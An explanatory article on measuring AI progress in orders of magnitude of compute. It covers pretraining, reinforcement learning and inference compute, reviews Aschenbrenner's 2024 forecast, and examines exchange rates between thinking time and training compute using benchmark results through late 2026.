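# Counting orders of magnitude of AI compute after the arrival of reasoning models

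## What is being counted, and what changed in late 2024

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic done to produce an AI model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. By May 2025, the largest training runs had passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

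Capability seemed to rise with this number, so some forecasters used it to predict what AI would be able to do and when. The best-known example is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. At the time, nearly all of a language model's training compute went into pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1. Much of its ability came from two other uses of compute, so a count based on pretraining no longer covered the main source of improvement.

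### Orders of magnitude

Forecasters usually count in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, two OOMs are a factor of 100, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. The number of OOMs in a factor is its base-10 logarithm, so multiplying factors means adding OOMs. Suppose a developer uses 4 times as many chips as last time and runs them for 2.5 times as long. Compute goes up by a factor of 4 × 2.5 = 10, which in OOMs is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. If a better algorithm also makes each FLOP 3.2 times as effective, that adds half an OOM, for a total of 1.5. Forecasters use the term "effective compute" for physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Epoch AI's growth rate of 4.4 times a year is 0.64 OOMs a year, or one OOM about every 19 months.

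Adding orders of magnitude (OOMs) only works for factors that multiply each other. Compute used in separate stages has to be added as ordinary amounts. If pretraining takes 10²⁴ FLOP and a later stage takes 10²³, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁴, so the later stage has raised it by 0.04 OOMs. If the later stage then becomes ten times bigger, it grows by a full OOM, but the total grows by only 0.26. When reading that a lab has scaled up "by an order of magnitude", it's easy to confuse growth in one stage with growth in the total.

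Charts of AI progress mostly put compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal factors, so the step from 10²³ to 10²⁴ is as long as the step from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that if scores rise in a straight line on such a chart, steady gains require exponentially growing compute. If one order of magnitude (OOM) of compute raises a score by ten percentage points, the next ten points require ten times as much compute.

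### One problem, three uses of compute

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published an unusually full account of how it built a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before it answers. One problem in the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. The answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, which equals 1 when a = 3. Compute goes into the model's answer at three points.

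In **pretraining**, the developer splits a large amount of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behavior) to make that token a little more likely. DeepSeek trained its base model this way on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. The equation above has no special role at this stage. The model learns what tends to follow when somebody squares both sides of an equation, along with many other patterns in the text.

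**Reinforcement learning (RL).** Here the model practices on problems and learns from its scores. To make a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company gave the base model questions whose answers a program could check. For each question:

1. The model wrote 16 separate attempts, each up to 32,768 tokens long (65,536 late in training).
2. A simple program checked the final answer. It gave no marks for the quality of the reasoning, though it did reward the model for setting its reasoning apart from its answer.
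3. The training program compared each attempt with the other 15, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.
4. It then adjusted the parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, with limits on how far one update could move the model.

If 4 of the 16 attempts at the equation are right, each right one gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, every attempt gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so the difficulty of the problems matters a lot in this kind of training.

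DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these updates with 32 questions in each, for about 5.3 million attempts in total. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, although the reward did not depend on length. An intermediate version, working on the equation above, squared both sides twice, got a messy quartic, wrote "wait" several times and went back to the start.

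**Inference.** After training, the parameters stay fixed. When a user types in the equation, the model produces its reasoning and then its answer one token at a time, with a pass through the network for each token. Longer reasoning therefore takes more compute, and so does sampling more than one answer. DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's AIME accuracy to 86.7% with no further training by sampling many answers and taking the most common one. Inference uses compute every time a question comes in, whereas pretraining and RL happen once per model.

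### Why pretraining compute was a good proxy

For a start, outsiders could estimate it. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much, so another 4. That gives the rule that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used for their estimates: about 6 FLOP per parameter per training token, or

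C ≈ 6ND

where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Some newer models activate only a fraction of their parameters for any given token. For these, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, counts just the active part. DeepSeek's base model has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion per token.

The table applies the rule to that model and to three older ones, using the sizes listed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). GPT-3 is an OpenAI model from 2020; Gopher and Chinchilla came from DeepMind.

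| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | 6ND, in FLOP | OOMs above GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 0 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.2 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 |

The rule is rough but good enough for counting factors of ten. Hoffmann and colleagues' more careful figure for Gopher is 5.76 × 10²³, about 14% higher than the rule's estimate. The rule also leaves out computation that grows with context length. This was small at the 1,024 tokens Kaplan and colleagues mostly used in 2020, but often isn't for a model that writes tens of thousands of tokens.

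When a developer keeps N and D secret, Epoch AI estimates compute by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed per chip, and the share of that speed the run achieved (typically 30–50%). Its 90% ranges extend a factor of 3 either way for its best estimates and a factor of 31, or 1.5 OOMs, for its most speculative, such as GPT-4. These estimates are a weak basis for a forecast that depends on a difference of half an OOM.

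The other thing that recommended pretraining compute was that it predicted something. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, and Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, across eight OOMs. In other words, each tenfold increase cut the loss by about 11%. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data:

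$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is never fully predictable. The other terms shrink as the model and its data grow. So a developer could train small models, fit the curve and estimate a large model's loss fairly well before paying to train it.

Loss is not the same as capability, but the two moved together well enough that Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* treats compute figures as crucial for comparing models accurately. The link is tighter within a family of models than between families. Chinchilla, for example, had the same compute budget as Gopher but was a quarter of the size and trained on over four times the data, and it beat Gopher by more than seven points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Effective compute is meant to capture differences like this one.

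The choice of parameter count N and training tokens D also came to depend on inference. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often use far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run.

### Where the count broke

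If every one of R1-Zero's 5.3 million training attempts had run to the maximum length, the model would have generated about 210 billion tokens. Generating those tokens and training on them would have taken on the order of 10²³ FLOP at most, a few percent of the compute used for pretraining. Epoch AI has a higher estimate for the finished R1 model, about 6 × 10²³ FLOP or 20% of pretraining, which assumes about two trillion generated tokens. R1 and R1-Zero were trained differently, so the two figures needn't match, but R1-Zero's published settings suggest that the higher figure is too high for R1-Zero. Even a 20% increase adds only 0.08 OOMs to total training compute, so someone tracking only that total would have expected almost no change from a stage that multiplied R1-Zero's AIME accuracy by five.

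The training total doesn't include inference. Generating a token needs only the forward pass, at 2 FLOP per active parameter, so a 10,000-token answer from a model of this size takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP. It would take billions of such answers to equal the pretraining run, but popular models do produce billions. If a developer makes each answer ten times longer, total inference compute also rises tenfold.

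### From o1 to the models of December 2026

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives AIME scores of 12% for GPT-4o, its earlier general-purpose model, and 74% for o1. Its charts show accuracy rising with both RL compute and thinking time. OpenAI also wrote that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those on pretraining. It announced o1's successor, o3, that December.

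DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 with a public training recipe, and within months Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft had reasoning models too. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and at the launch it showed a chart that Epoch AI interprets as meaning o3 used ten times o1's RL compute. By October 2025 Ord was writing that pretraining growth had stalled and that developers were now scaling RL and inference. That may have been fair then, but it describes 2026 poorly. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits big bets on pretraining as well as RL and alignment for the model, which was released on 3 September 2026 (Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

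Contests like AIME long ago stopped separating the best models, so comparisons now rely on composite scores such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

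That lead lasted about two months. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived the following week, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked it just behind Fable 5.2 and ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The same two models also top the ECI. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

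Comparing these models by compute is harder than comparing GPT-3 with Gopher, partly because of secrecy. A model also now has a range of scores, depending on how much effort the user allows, and OpenAI reports the best result at any effort setting. Newer models can also need less written reasoning for the same work, so a longer chain of thought is not a reliable sign of a better model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, advertises better results on demanding tasks from fewer output tokens.

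Forecasting with OOMs therefore now raises three questions. How should RL and thinking time enter a count designed for pretraining? How much does a tenfold increase in each kind of compute improve models, given that there is no reason to expect the same gain from each? And have the predicted dates held up? Forecasts made in 2024 pointed mainly to 2027, which is now weeks away.

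## The 2024 count and its place for thinking time

Three months before OpenAI released o1, Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted in *Situational Awareness* that AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. His argument, in the essay's first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, depends on counting orders of magnitude (OOMs). The count includes numbers for training compute and better algorithms but none for thinking time, although he expected thinking time to matter a great deal.

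He calls the predicted level artificial general intelligence (AGI). Because people use that term loosely, his test is whether the system could fully automate his own job or his friends' jobs, including all the work of an AI researcher. He also makes a broader claim, that AI could automate basically all jobs that people could do remotely. The narrower claim matters for his argument because he expects automated researchers to solve whatever stands in the way of the rest. He allows for slower progress in robotics, and for regulation or social choices that delay adoption in medicine and law. At the end of 2027, a lack of AI doctors in hospitals therefore wouldn't refute him, but a leading lab that still depended on human researchers would be strong evidence against him.

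The count runs to the end of 2027, but that date is also somewhat flexible. The second chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, includes a slower variant in which AI can automate over 90% of AI research in 2027 or 2028, and the big acceleration comes a year later.

### Compute and algorithms

The argument starts from the years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He works out how many OOMs separated them, then how many more the next four years would bring. For physical compute he uses Epoch AI's estimates:

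| Model | Training compute, in FLOP | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 4 × 10²¹ | |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | about 2 OOMs |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ | about 1.5–2 OOMs |

That makes 3.5 to 4 OOMs in total. The essay's long-run trend is slower, at about 0.5 OOMs a year, a little below Epoch AI's current figure of 0.64.

The count includes better algorithms through effective compute, an idea that predates the essay. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) defines it by how much more efficient it is to train a 2018 model than it would have been to scale up 2012 models until they were equally capable. It estimates that the effective compute of the largest experiments grew 7.5 million-fold from 2012 to 2018. Physical compute accounts for a factor of 300,000, and algorithms for the remaining factor of 25, or 1.4 OOMs. That is about 0.23 OOMs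 a year, though the paper describes its algorithmic estimate as conservative.

*Situational Awareness* uses twice that rate, about 0.5 OOMs a year, taken from later work on image recognition between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. At this rate, the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4 would give 2 OOMs. Aschenbrenner puts the gain at 1 to 2 OOMs because there may have been only about two years of algorithmic progress to count. GPT-3 was mostly a bigger GPT-2, and OpenAI had apparently finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022.

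Prices give a rough check on how much algorithms contributed. GPT-4 cost about as much per token at its release as GPT-3 had. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, a model's parameter count grows by half as many OOMs as its training compute, and the cost of running a model roughly follows its parameter count. The flat price therefore suggests that algorithms supplied roughly half the growth in effective compute. Aschenbrenner calls this calculation naive, and it is, because a company can also make a model cheaper to run in ways that don't make training more efficient.

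His full count looks like this:

| Driver | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical training compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess about 2 |
| Base effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | from base model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

The best guess of 5 OOMs is higher than the 4 that two drivers would add at half an OOM a year each over four years. A later chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, partly explains the difference. It counts physical compute from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4. From then to the end of 2027 is 5.3 years, enough for about 2.7 OOMs. Adding 2 for algorithms gives 4.7.

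Five OOMs is a factor of 100,000. Aschenbrenner illustrates it by saying that if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading lab in 2027 could train a GPT-4-level model in a minute. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, so his illustration is about right. He also expects "another GPT-2-to-GPT-4-sized" jump. The first such jump took at least 4.5 OOMs, or a factor of 30,000, but the low end of his range is 3 OOMs, a factor of only 1,000.

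### Unhobbling has no number

Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" to mean changes that release abilities a model already has, such as training on human feedback, chain of thought, tools, longer context and software that organizes a model's work into steps. These changes can improve performance a lot. He cites results from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which the GPT-4 base model completed 5% of a set of tasks for AI agents. The version OpenAI first released completed 20%, and the same base model with better post-training, tools and agent software completed nearly 40%.

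Early in the chapter, he proposes to trace all three drivers in units of effective compute, but he doesn't do this for unhobbling. According to its caption, the main graph shows only base models and leaves out "unhobblings". He later writes that it's "hard to put these on a unified effective compute scale" with the other two drivers. Yet the 2027 claim depends on unhobbling. The five OOMs are supposed to make a model smarter, but the step from a smart chatbot to something that can do a researcher's job comes from unhobbling, which has no number in the table.

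Some later summaries of the essay add a third half-OOM a year for unhobbling. Neither the chapter's text nor its 32 notes contain that figure. The chapter opens with rates for compute and algorithmic efficiency but only describes unhobbling. *Situational Awareness* is clearer in its second chapter, which gives half an OOM a year for algorithmic efficiencies "alone", with the gains from unhobbling "on top".

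Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* gives no exact number for unhobbling, but it says the gains are at least roughly similar in size to those from compute and algorithmic efficiency. The PDF edition also has a chart of all three drivers, captioned a "rough illustration". The extra half-OOM could come from either the remark or the chart. Aschenbrenner also writes that algorithmic progress, including unhobbling, may be a majority of the gains. This doesn't determine the rate of unhobbling, because if compute and efficiency contribute equally, any positive amount of unhobbling makes algorithmic progress the majority.

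He cites a survey for gains of 5 to 30 times, but its results show why a single rate would be hard to defend. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) collected published results for such techniques and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. This factor, which they call the compute-equivalent gain, varies enormously with the test. Training a model to follow instructions gave a gain of more than 3,900 times at following instructions, more than 130 times on some other language benchmarks, and none on many more. That is a range of 0 to about 3.6 OOMs for one technique. The survey also gives no estimate of the techniques' combined effect.

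### The test-time compute overhang

Thinking time appears in the essay as one kind of unhobbling. In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote, GPT-4 could make good use of only hundreds of tokens in a chain of thought, which he compared to a person thinking for a few minutes. He called the unused potential beyond that a "test-time compute overhang", and laid it out in steps:

| Tokens of thinking | Human equivalent | Increase in test-time compute |
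| --- | --- | --- |
| Hundreds | A few minutes | ChatGPT in 2024 |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 OOM |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 3 OOMs |
| Millions | Multiple months | 4 OOMs |

The table is based on a person thinking at about 100 tokens a minute and working 40 hours a week. Three minutes is then 300 tokens, a workweek is 240,000, and three months is about 3 million, so the four OOMs are correct under those assumptions.

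Aschenbrenner thought a fairly small fix might be enough. A little RL could teach a model to notice its errors, make plans and search over possible solutions. He imagined it writing something like "let me double check that". This was a good forecast. Seven months later, DeepSeek published R1-Zero, which had learned through RL to recheck its work. Its limit of 32,768 tokens per attempt already falls in the table's third row.

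To estimate how much training compute 4 OOMs of thinking could replace, Aschenbrenner used a rate from Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), which found that for programs that play the board game Hex, about 1.2 OOMs of test-time compute could replace 1 OOM of training compute. If language models behaved similarly, Aschenbrenner wrote, 4 OOMs of test-time compute might equal 3 OOMs of pretraining, very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

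At the rate he cites, the answer is a little higher:

$$\frac{4}{1.2} \approx 3.3$$

Jones's own figure is a factor of 15 in test-time compute for each factor of 10 in training compute. A factor of 15 is 1.18 OOMs, so four OOMs of test-time compute would equal about 3.4 OOMs of training compute. Aschenbrenner therefore rounded down, and the difference is significant because 3.3 OOMs is a factor of about 2,000, while 3 OOMs is a factor of 1,000. But caution was reasonable. Jones varied the size of the search only from 1 to 512 positions, or 2.7 OOMs, so an increase of four OOMs goes beyond the data even for Hex.

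The comparison with GPT-3 and GPT-4 reaches 3 OOMs only if it includes better algorithms, as the price calculation above does. Physical compute alone grew by only 1.5 to 2 OOMs between the two models.

Even the rounded figure of 3 extra OOMs would be worth three years of the essay's trend, in which base effective compute grows by about one OOM a year. Added to the best guess for 2027, it would turn 5 OOMs into 8. Others expected much less at the time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, argues that post-training improvements were unlikely to let a model match others with orders of magnitude more pretraining, and suggests that regulators could allow a margin of about one order of magnitude for future techniques.

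### What the count lacked

Aschenbrenner anticipated the new axis but had no agreed unit for it. An OOM of training compute means ten times as many FLOP for a whole model, while an OOM in the overhang table means ten times as many tokens for one piece of work. Adding them requires a conversion rate, and the only one in the chapter comes from the board game Hex.

Tokens are also a poor measure of compute, because a bigger model uses more FLOP per token. They aren't a reliable measure of human effort either. At 100 tokens a minute, DeepSeek's limit of 32,768 tokens would equal about five and a half hours of thought on one question, whereas the AIME gives students three hours for 15 questions.

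There's no reason to expect a constant exchange rate. On *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, Claude 4.6 Opus improved a lot with a larger thinking budget, while GPT 5.4 Pro improved very little between its second-highest and highest settings.

*Situational Awareness* estimates the cost and power draw of larger training clusters. A cluster one OOM above GPT-4's costs billions of dollars and draws about 100 megawatts. At four OOMs, it costs over a trillion dollars and draws 100 gigawatts, more than 20% of US electricity production. Readers can use these figures to judge how many OOMs are affordable, but Aschenbrenner gives no such figures for thinking time. In a note, he expects inference to take a strong majority of chips, but he doesn't work out how much thinking they would allow.

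In its second chapter, *Situational Awareness* estimates that the chips available for inference in 2027 could generate about a trillion tokens an hour, or 24 trillion a day. That is enough for 80 billion answers a day at 300 tokens each, or 8 million at 3 million tokens each. At the price Aschenbrenner assumes, $0.03 per thousand tokens, a 3-million-token answer, or three months' worth of thinking, costs about $90. A company would pay that for a research project, but nobody would pay it for help with a recipe. Four more OOMs of tokens per answer may therefore be affordable for some tasks but impossible as an average over all of them.

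Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025, or 1.2 OOMs. Roughly half of it went to inference in 2025. Using less compute per token can make this capacity go further, but most of a four-OOM increase would have to come from something other than more chips.

Aschenbrenner converts the trillion tokens an hour into about 200 million human-equivalents, assuming 100 tokens a minute per person. He then reserves half the chips for experiments, which leaves 100 million automated researchers. He adds in a note that this estimate already allows for extra test-time compute. That holds only if a model needs no more tokens than a person to do the same thinking. If it needs 1,000 tokens for a minute of a researcher's thought, the 200 million human-equivalents become 20 million.

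Chain of thought shows how easily a forecaster can count the same gain twice. Aschenbrenner credits it with the equivalent of more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on math and reasoning problems. Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of more than ninefold on many benchmarks, but they also note that the technique uses about ten times as much inference compute. A forecaster who enters one OOM for the technique and another for the longer answers adds two OOMs for a single improvement.

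With reasoning models, the same gain can be counted in even more places. The RL run adds to physical training compute, the skill it teaches looks like unhobbling, and the longer answers look like growth in test-time compute. The essay has no rule for deciding which of these gets the credit.

Algorithmic efficiency also mixes different kinds of gains. To show how fast algorithms improve, *Situational Awareness* cites a nearly thousandfold drop, in under two years, in the cost of scoring about 50% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The comparison starts with Minerva, a model that reached that score by answering each question 64 times and taking the most common answer, so some of the saving came from no longer needing 64 answers. Aschenbrenner warns that these are gains in inference efficiency, which may not carry over to training.

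### The data wall and a possible shortcut

The essay's longest caveat is about a shortage of text. Meta had already trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a copy of much of the internet, held over 100 trillion, but only about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. Under the Chinchilla rule, 100 times as much compute calls for ten times as much data, which for Llama 3 would be more than 150 trillion tokens.

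Aschenbrenner guessed that the labs would get past this with synthetic data, self-play or RL, but he saw "a very real chance things stall out". He had little evidence for his optimism, as he partly acknowledged. The labs had stopped publishing the relevant research, so he relied on the confidence of insiders such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and on analogies with people learning from textbooks and the Go program AlphaGo improving by playing against itself.

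He also thought unhobbling might disappoint and leave the world with expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers. But a simple change that released the test-time compute overhang could bring AGI earlier than the trend suggested. RL was a possible way both to get around the data wall and to release the overhang, so the best and worst cases depended partly on the same research.

The range of 3 to 6 OOMs does not account well for a shortage of data, which could reduce the improvement from each OOM even if the labs added all five, or for longer thinking, which could produce further improvements.

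## What a tenfold increase in thinking time buys

A model that gets ten times as much compute for a question can use it in several ways. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) divides these into sequential methods, parallel methods and mixtures of the two.

The simplest sequential method is a longer chain of thought. The simplest parallel method is repeated sampling, in which the model makes many separate attempts and a majority vote or a verifier (a program or another model that scores answers) picks one. Search combines the two methods. The model writes several possible next steps, scores the partial solutions and continues from the best ones. Long agent runs are mostly sequential, since the model writes code, runs it, reads the result and tries something else, sometimes for millions of tokens.

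Both the compute used and the accuracy gained are easy to miscount. Two search methods can return the same number of finished answers while using very different amounts of compute, because scoring partial solutions also takes compute, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out. Accuracy is easy to miscount in repeated sampling because many studies generate, say, 100 answers and count the question as solved if any of them is right. But a user gets one answer, so Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, separates this "coverage" from the accuracy of the answer the system returns. R1-Zero's 86.7% on AIME is the accuracy of returned answers, since a majority vote chose each one, while many of the most impressive sampling curves show coverage.

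### Why the gains look like a straight line

*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) recounts Ord's reading of OpenAI's well-known chart for o1, in which about 100 times as much thinking raised the model's AIME score from around 20% to around 80%, or 30 percentage points per OOM. This figure is rough because OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis and plotted only a few points. The rate also can't continue for another full OOM, because the score would exceed 100%.

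Repeated sampling is the easiest case in which to see where the straight line comes from. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

For a single problem this isn't a straight line at all. With p = 1%, the chance is 1% for one attempt, 10% for ten, 63% for 100 and almost 100% for 1,000. A benchmark, however, averages over problems of very different difficulty. Suppose it has five equal groups of problems, with success rates per attempt of 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and zero:

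| Attempts per problem | Problems solved at least once | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | |
| 10 | 15% | 13 points |
| 100 | 35% | 20 points |
| 1,000 | 55% | 20 points |
| 10,000 | 73% | 18 points |
| 100,000 | 80% | 7 points |
| 1,000,000 | 80% | 0 points |

Each tenfold increase brings another group of problems within reach, until only the impossible ones are left. The gains are steady in the middle because the difficulties are spread evenly over several OOMs. That spread matters a lot for forecasting because putting a benchmark's average success rate into the formula overestimates the result, as Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. The average here is 2.2%, and a model with that chance on every problem would solve 89% of them in 100 attempts, compared with 35% here.

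A similar argument applies to one long chain of thought. Each problem takes the model some number of tokens, and the model's score at a given token budget is the share of problems it can solve within that budget. If the score rises in a straight line against the logarithm of the budget, about as many problems take 10,000 to 100,000 tokens as take 1,000 to 10,000. So the slope depends partly on which problems the benchmark's designers chose.

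Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) found this flattening when they tested 19 open models on mathematics and science questions in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of FLOP per question, then flattened. On MATH500 and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it flattened below 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is about ten times what a 10,000-token answer from DeepSeek-R1 takes. On AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it flattened at much higher compute. Most of the points on these curves are different models, so the curves mix the effects of more thinking and better models. The study also found that 97% of the models used more compute on their wrong answers than on their right ones.

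*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) compares effort settings within model families, which is a cleaner test. AIME scores still improved at the highest settings, while scores on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on recall, barely moved. In some cases, more effort lowered accuracy. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) measures how much performance six models lose under token caps as low as 1,000. Without tight caps, their average use ranged from 4,844 tokens for Gemini 3 Flash to 18,099 for Qwen-3.6-Plus. The models that used fewer tokens tended to lose less under the caps, so the same cut in thinking time can hurt some models much more than others.

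### The exchange rate with pretraining

If scores also rise in a straight line with the logarithm of pretraining compute, the two slopes give an exchange rate. Write

$$S = a \log_{10} T + b \log_{10} I + c$$

where S is the score, T is pretraining compute, I is inference compute per task, and c is a constant. A tenfold increase in I adds b points. Getting b points from pretraining takes b/a OOMs, so one OOM of inference is worth b/a OOMs of pretraining. If pretraining adds 20 points per OOM and thinking adds 14, the rate is 0.7.

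Jones, whose work on Hex gave Aschenbrenner his rate, measured this directly. He trained about 200 models, saved copies throughout training, and varied how far they searched before each move. On a 9 × 9 board, combinations of training and search that gave equal playing strength fell along roughly straight lines on logarithmic axes. Along these lines, a tenfold increase in training offsets a 15-fold reduction in search, so the rate is 1/1.18, or 0.85 orders of magnitude of training for each order of magnitude of search. Jones had thought of test-time compute as much cheaper than training compute, so he was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

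Even in Hex, the trade between training and search had limits. More training could replace search only until the search was down to a single position, and each model's strength followed an S-curve as its search grew.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) looked at a wider set of techniques, including several for language models. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates of the largest trade that each one allows. The last column below divides the first span by the second:

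| Technique | Span in training | Span in inference | Training OOMs per inference OOM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller model, more training text | 1.2 OOMs | 0.7 OOMs | 1.7 |
| Tree search in games | 1.6 OOMs | 1.6 OOMs | 1.0 |
| Pruning (removing parameters) | about 1 OOM | about 1 OOM | about 1 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 OOMs | 6 OOMs | 0.5 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOMs | 0.7 |
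| Chain of thought | no estimate | no estimate | |

Their rule of thumb was that a developer can save about one OOM of compute in either training or inference by spending somewhat more than one OOM on the other. People still cite this rule for reasoning models, although the chain-of-thought row in the original table is empty.

There are now some data to fill it, though they're messy. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, grouped benchmark results by training compute and by tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 OOMs. It is smaller than that:

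$$\log_{10}\frac{1{,}600{,}000}{111{,}300} = \log_{10} 14.4 \approx 1.16$$

A difference of 1.4 OOMs would be a factor of 25, whereas the corrected factor is 14.4. This is very close to the 15 that Jones found for Hex, but probably by coincidence, since the GPQA comparison counts tokens and a smaller model uses less compute per token. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about 3.2 times fewer parameters. If these models followed the rule, 14.4 times as many tokens would take only 4.5 times as many FLOP, or 0.66 OOMs. One OOM of inference would then replace 1.5 OOMs of pretraining, rather than the 0.86 calculated from token counts. Both numbers are uncertain because actual models often depart from the rule. The two groups also contain different models, and better training methods may account for some of the gap.

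A more controlled experiment casts doubt on part of the trade. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) gave puzzles of adjustable length to five distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, smaller models trained to imitate it. One puzzle was to add up n numbers. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as n grew, but more slowly for larger models. The length scale of this decline was about 26 numbers for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 364 for the one with 70 billion, and it grew as model size to the power 0.69.

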